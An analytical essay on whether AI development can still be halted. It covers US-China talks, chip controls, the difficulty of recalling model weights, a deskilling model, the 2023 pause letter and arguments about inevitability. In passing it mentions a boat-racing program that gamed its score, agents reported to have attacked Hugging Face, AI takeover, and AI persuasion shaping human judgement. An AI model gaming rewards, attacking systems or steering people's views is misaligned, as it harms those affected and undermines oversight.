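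Bessent told CNBC that when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to make sure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The talks do not limit how powerful a model anyone may train, but they do resemble the exchange of information that Peter Barnett recommends as groundwork for inspections.

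Three days before that meeting, the United States announced new controls on chips. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from using the chips there. It may also make chips easier to track, which a future halt would require. But China threatened countermeasures, and a government that sees chip controls as a weapon against it will be less willing to let in inspectors.

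### Why a model is hard to recall

A company can withdraw a model by switching it off if the model exists only on its own computers, but not if it has published the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Amazon's Ergo is an open-weight model, so anyone may download it, alter it and run it on their own machines. Amazon could stop offering the weights, but it couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

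Barnett writes that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it. He therefore thinks it is much easier to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to control its use afterwards.

A state that stole a bomb design would still need nuclear material and the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the result of its developers' skill without learning the skill themselves, much as a laboratory does when it buys a machine to copy DNA.

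A copied model still needs chips, electricity and people to run it. Chips wear out, and if nobody made any more, the copies would eventually become useless. But nobody is likely to end chip production to recall one model. Improving a model also takes more skill than running it, and Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier. If training stopped for a generation, much of that skill might fade, as it did among weapons designers. But this loss would not hold back development if the surviving models could do the research themselves.

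Governments would also struggle to prove to each other that they had deleted every copy of a model. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves earlier versions, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If 200 copies exist and inspectors have an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance that they destroy them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Unlike a surviving warhead, a surviving copy of a model can be used to recreate all the others.

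This matters only for models that are worth recalling. If the open models now in circulation are harmless, their permanence is harmless too.

### Could people relearn what they hand over?

People could keep using existing AI models after a halt to training, but they might have to stop if those models proved dangerous or no longer worked. Barnett rates dependence as difficult to reverse because the drawbacks of restraint become more obvious as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to rely on AI. Investors in data centres are also counting on further progress, so a halt could lose them money even if ordinary users barely noticed it.

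People may also lose the skills they would need to manage without it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with an equation for human capability *H*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full):

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

*D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, so 1 − *D* is the share they still practise. The first term of the equation is learning, at a rate set by α. People learn faster when they have some skill to build on, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number ε allows for teaching people who have no skill. The last term is forgetting, at a rate set by β, which speeds up as people delegate more. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds their own and when others are delegating too.

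When Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with these rules, human capability fell steeply once *K* passed a threshold of about 0.85.

| AI capability (*K*) | Human capability in the long run (*H*) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

They call this the enrichment paradox, because the better a tool is, the worse off its users are if they lose it. They estimate *K* by dividing an AI system's scores on professional tests by human experts' scores. On that measure, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, although they warn that test scores may overstate what AI can do in real work.

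The evidence for the model is much weaker than its precision suggests. Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from four studies. In one, students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than others on an exam without it, and in another, doctors became 21% worse at finding growths in the bowel after 12 weeks with an AI assistant. They calculated each rate from a single number in one study, so the model was almost certain to match the studies' results.

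Park and colleagues' main test used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. The model fits these scores closely with only three adjustable numbers. But they used the spread of the internet, not AI, as the cause of decline in the model, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The average score for developed countries fell by 28 points over the period. Seventeen of those points were lost after 2018, when the pandemic also closed schools. Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish a cause.

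They also claim that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. Their own equation doesn't support this. If people stop delegating altogether, the time to get from no skill to half of full skill is

*T* = [ln((0.5 + ε)/0.5) − ln ε] / [α(1 + ε)]

With their standard values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, relearning takes about 92 units of time. They give 2,000 in one place and 78 in another, and 78 is roughly what the equation gives for people who start with 1% of full skill. If a unit is a month, 92 units is less than eight years. Even if ε were a hundred times smaller, relearning would take only about twice as long.

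In this model, the loss lasts because people have no reason to stop delegating while the AI is better than they are, so they never practise. They could recover their capability but wouldn't choose to, which is a weaker kind of irreversibility than the loss of a species. A rule could make them practise. In simulations with *K* at 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises their long-run capability from 0.159 to 0.305.

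A model like this can show that a few plausible assumptions are enough to produce a sudden collapse, but not that real societies meet them. It treats skill as a single number, whereas a society has textbooks, schools and some people who keep practising because they enjoy it. The threshold also depends on random variation among the simulated people, because in the equations alone a fully skilled population that delegates nothing stays stable until *K* reaches 1. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis, which researchers could test by taking AI away from groups that had relied on it to different degrees and seeing whether the most dependent failed to recover.

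Any such loss is probably at an early stage. Most people who learned their work before ChatGPT are still alive, and many are still doing it, so they could teach others. The ploughmen replaced by tractors could also have taught their trade for a while, but they retired without training apprentices.

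## Has a chance to stop AI already been missed?

If governments can still halt AI training in late 2026, the last chance to stop AI has not yet passed. But an easier chance may have, because getting three or four companies to hold back a few years ago might have been much simpler than arranging a treaty between rival states is today. "We missed our chance" can therefore mean either that no chance is left or only that an easier one has gone.

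### What people in the field have said

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 and said he regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023).

Hinton has since explained what kind of regret he means. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) quotes him as saying, "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again." *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025) reports that he told an interviewer a year later that guilty regret means having done something you knew was wrong at the time. He feels none, but he is sorry that AI is arriving faster than he expected. NDTV reports that in January 2026 he said it made him "very sad that I put my life into developing this stuff". These statements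 are consistent, because Hinton thinks he acted reasonably on the evidence he had and regrets how the facts turned out.

He is more pessimistic about the future. "I don't think there's any chance that we'll stop the development of AI," he said in One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025). He argued that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has too many good uses, and that monitoring it would require access to every country's servers, which governments would refuse. But he thought rival countries could work together to prevent an AI takeover, as the Americans and Soviets did to prevent nuclear war.

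Dario Amodei of Anthropic has changed his mind about slowing AI but not about stopping it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". Quartz took the essay to mean that the prize is too great for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow down. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was asking the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The essay links its central phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. Amodei said he wasn't asking anyone to halt training. He thought that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

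In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a halt was infeasible, but added that if he and his colleagues stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". The two statements are consistent because "we" means Anthropic, while he considers it infeasible to stop everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with both men. They write on the If Anyone Builds It website that humanity "absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress", and that people who deny this about AI don't understand that superintelligence would kill everyone. That explanation doesn't fit Hinton very well, because he thinks a superintelligent AI could wipe us out and still sees no chance of stopping AI.

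### The pause of 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, did not sign, and the pause never happened.

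The table lists what someone would have to claim to call this a missed chance. Hinton's decision to work on AI at all, an earlier candidate that he himself has considered, appears beside it.

| | The 2023 pause | Hinton's early research |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have acted | A few AI companies, or governments | Hinton |
| When | Spring 2023 | The 1980s or before |
| What they could have done | Pause the largest training runs for six months | Choose another subject |
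| What would have followed | Time to agree on safety rules | A later arrival for today's AI |
| Standard | Risk of catastrophe | Risk of catastrophe |

AI companies could have paused when the open letter called for it in March 2023. Very few of them could train a model on GPT-4's scale, and any of those could have held back. The signatories also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No company could be sure its rivals would pause too (Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company that July), which made a joint pause difficult but not impossible.

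The six-month pause on large training runs proposed in 2023 would not have stopped AI, and the signatories of the open letter calling for it didn't claim that it would. Calling 2023 the missed chance to stop AI therefore assumes that the pause would have led to something longer.

By itself, the pause might have changed very little. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Companies could also have spent the six months buying chips and improving their methods. If that let them make up four of the six months, the pause would have delayed AI by only two. But suppose there was a 5% chance that governments would have used the time to set up lasting controls, which would have held AI back by ten years. The expected delay from that alone would be six months, or less than three weeks if the chance was 0.5%.

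Nobody can settle which figure is closer, but Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives some reason to favor the lower one. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, and six months is not long for a legislature to act.

People also disagree about whether more time would have been useful. Amodei writes that a pause "made little sense back then", because nobody could say what to do with it. The models of 2023 could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, so he thought studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had an interest in this conclusion, since Anthropic was already competing with OpenAI, but there is a good argument for it. A pause in 2023 would have delayed the first models worth studying as well as the dangerous ones, so researchers would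 have had no more time to study the former before the latter appeared. A pause now would give them more time, because models worth studying already exist.

The argument works only for safety research that needs advanced models. The signatories wanted companies to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could have started in 2023, because learning how to inspect a company doesn't require a dangerous model. I think governments and companies missed a chance to start building the means to stop AI, though the pause was probably not a missed chance to stop it.

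Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who work on AI and ethics, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical threats and ignored how AI was already being misused. A pause in training would have done little about that misuse even if every company had complied, because existing models would have stayed in use.

### Earlier chances

Hinton could have chosen another subject, but he says that without him AI might have come only "a week or two" later, whereas losing Newton or Einstein would have held science back a lot. He also expected AI to be mainly good, for example in health care and education. If he is right, it makes little sense to say that he should have stopped it, because quitting would probably have changed little and the evidence he had didn't give him good reason to quit.

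A delay of a week or two seems too short, though. Hinton told One Decision that for about fifty years people in AI dismissed neural networks as rubbish. If few people work on an idea, the loss of one of them should matter more. He also trained many of the scientists who later led the field (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). But several researchers independently worked out versions of backpropagation, the training method he helped popularize. His absence might have delayed today's AI by years, but it is very unlikely to have prevented it.

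A more promising moment came in 2018 and 2019, when OpenAI built its first GPT models. Jack Clark, who worked there with Amodei and later co-founded Anthropic, recalls in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) that they felt they were "seeing around a corner others didn't know was there" and were a little frightened. Clark doesn't call this a missed chance. But if others hadn't seen what was coming, OpenAI could have gained more time by keeping quiet than any company could in 2023. It did withhold the full GPT-2 model for nine months because it feared misuse, but went on to build larger models.

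Clark was speaking in 2025, so hindsight may have sharpened his memory, but some of the evidence dates from December 2016. That month he and Amodei published an account of a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove its boat in circles to collect points, repeatedly setting it on fire. So they knew that an AI system could pursue the wrong goal, but not that a large language model would be dangerous. That was a good reason to be careful about publishing, but a weaker reason to abandon the research. Google also published the design of the transformer in 2017, so somebody else would probably have tried making language models larger within a few years.

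### "We will wish we had stopped it"

People can also make this kind of judgement in advance, by predicting that we will one day wish we had stopped AI. This prediction does not obviously add anything to an ordinary argument for stopping now. If we will regret AI because it will do great harm, that harm is already a reason to stop, and anyone who doubts the harm will doubt the regret too.

The prediction would carry some weight of its own if people in the future knew more than we do. A patient, for example, might sensibly choose the treatment she expects to favour once she has seen her test results. But she needs some way to predict which treatment that will be. For AI, that prediction requires evidence about what AI will do, and the ordinary argument is already based on that evidence.

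People might also regret stopping AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would have produced similar cures, the families of people who died without them might wish nobody had stopped it. An argument from regret therefore has to compare how likely and how serious each regret would be, which an ordinary comparison of risks and benefits already does.

Predicting regret takes away an excuse people could otherwise use later. Hinton can say he feels no guilt because he wasn't very aware of the risks. Someone who goes ahead in 2026 while sincerely believing that people will regret it could not use that excuse if the belief came true. This doesn't apply to someone who sees a small chance of regret and has good reason to accept the risk.

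The prediction that "we will wish we had stopped it" also applies only to disasters that people survive. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody will be left to wish anything.

Some people make the opposite prediction, that future generations will be grateful for AI. The contraceptive pill, discussed earlier, may have changed the standards by which people judge it. AI could influence how people judge it more directly, because they may ask AI systems what to think. Hinton says these systems are already about as persuasive as people and will become much more persuasive.

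Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and that people approve of it 90% of the time when it has turned out well. When it has turned out badly, they approve 20% of the time if their judgement is independent and 80% of the time if AI has shaped their judgement.

| | Chance it went well, if people approve | Chance it went badly, if people regret it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement | 82% | 89% |
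| Judgement shaped by AI | 53% | 67% |

When AI has shaped people's judgement in its favour, their approval is almost useless as evidence. Their regret is somewhat better evidence, because they reached it despite that influence. If the influence ran the other way, for example because a few dramatic accidents had made people hate a technology that mostly helped them, approval would be the better evidence. So a forecast that people will be glad of AI, or regret it, should include an explanation of how they will reach that view.

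### Forecasts and theories of history

Predictions about what AI will do may depend less on technical knowledge than they seem to. Fisher and Severini examine the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks. They argue that people who expect AGI to transform society disagree with sceptics mainly about history and technological change, not about the machines. The two sides differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological growth will speed up, stay steady or stall.

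The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, expects technology as a whole to keep growing exponentially. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks growth under competition eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve. The two curves are indistinguishable in early data. After four years, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 16, while one that starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 15.8. After ten years, the first reaches 1,024 and the second about 506.

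Both methods have produced wrong predictions. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal output to predict that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. Surveys of experts don't solve the problem. Fisher and Severini note that one of the surveys Bostrom relied on in 2014 had a response rate of 31%, and that most respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who attend such conferences probably already think AGI is worth worrying about.

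Fisher and Severini interpret what prominent writers have said and don't measure how forecasters actually form their views. The technical evidence has also become harder to dismiss since they wrote in January 2025. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Sceptics who expected an early plateau have to explain that change, though it doesn't show which curve future progress will follow.

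Their criticism also applies mainly to people who are *certain* that AI will transform society. The case for stopping AI doesn't depend on certainty, since a 5% risk was enough in the earlier example of a technology that might prove disastrous.

### Can people make AI inevitable by believing that it is?

Fisher and Severini claim that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. People who think a rival is bound to build it will want to build it first. To see when this could happen, suppose two governments are each deciding whether to race. The table shows how well one of them does.

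| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 6 | 4 |

If the government thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 6*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 2*q*. Holding back is better only if *q* is more than a half. If each government puts the other's chance of holding back at 60%, both will hold back. If a famous scientist then persuades them that the race is inevitable, and each lowers its estimate to 40%, both will race and the scientist will seem to have been right.

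If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 6, because the winner would dominate the loser, the governments would be in the same position as the two kingdoms with steel furnaces. Each would race even if it were sure the other wouldn't, so claims about inevitability would make no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the value of racing alone far below 6, since they think the winner dies too. President Trump seems to put it much higher. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". Whether believing that a race is inevitable can cause it therefore depends partly on how dangerous governments think AI is.

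The reply to Fisher and Severini is that racing has other causes. Hinton blames short-term profits in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry* reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that they could not slow down because of "geopolitical adversaries". Even Amodei's September plan is conditional on China not overtaking the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A company that thought AGI was possible but avoidable would still have these reasons to want it first.

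I find this reply mostly convincing. People race because they think AI is achievable and valuable. The belief that someone will build it anyway mainly removes a reason for holding back, as in Hinton's "normal excuse".

Both kinds of cause contributed to the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany was interested in uranium. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the letter as a warning that set off the race it was meant to guard against. Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, and Einstein deeply regretted signing. Fear of a rival helped to start the race, but it wasn't enough by itself. The letter at first produced little more than a small committee, and the full American project followed only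 after British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, by which time there was a war to win.

Beliefs matter more when few people make the decisions. In his January essay Amodei called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The same could be true of his own claim that powerful AI is inevitable, because he runs one of the few companies that could slow its arrival. When he called for a slower pace in September, Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit outside evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Promises are easy to make, but the exchange suggests that what one leader says can affect what a rival is willing to do.

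Saying that it is already too late can also help make it true, by persuading people to give up while they still have a chance. But people can have good reason to campaign for a halt even if they will probably fail, like the campaigners in the earlier example who had a 20% chance of getting a ban.
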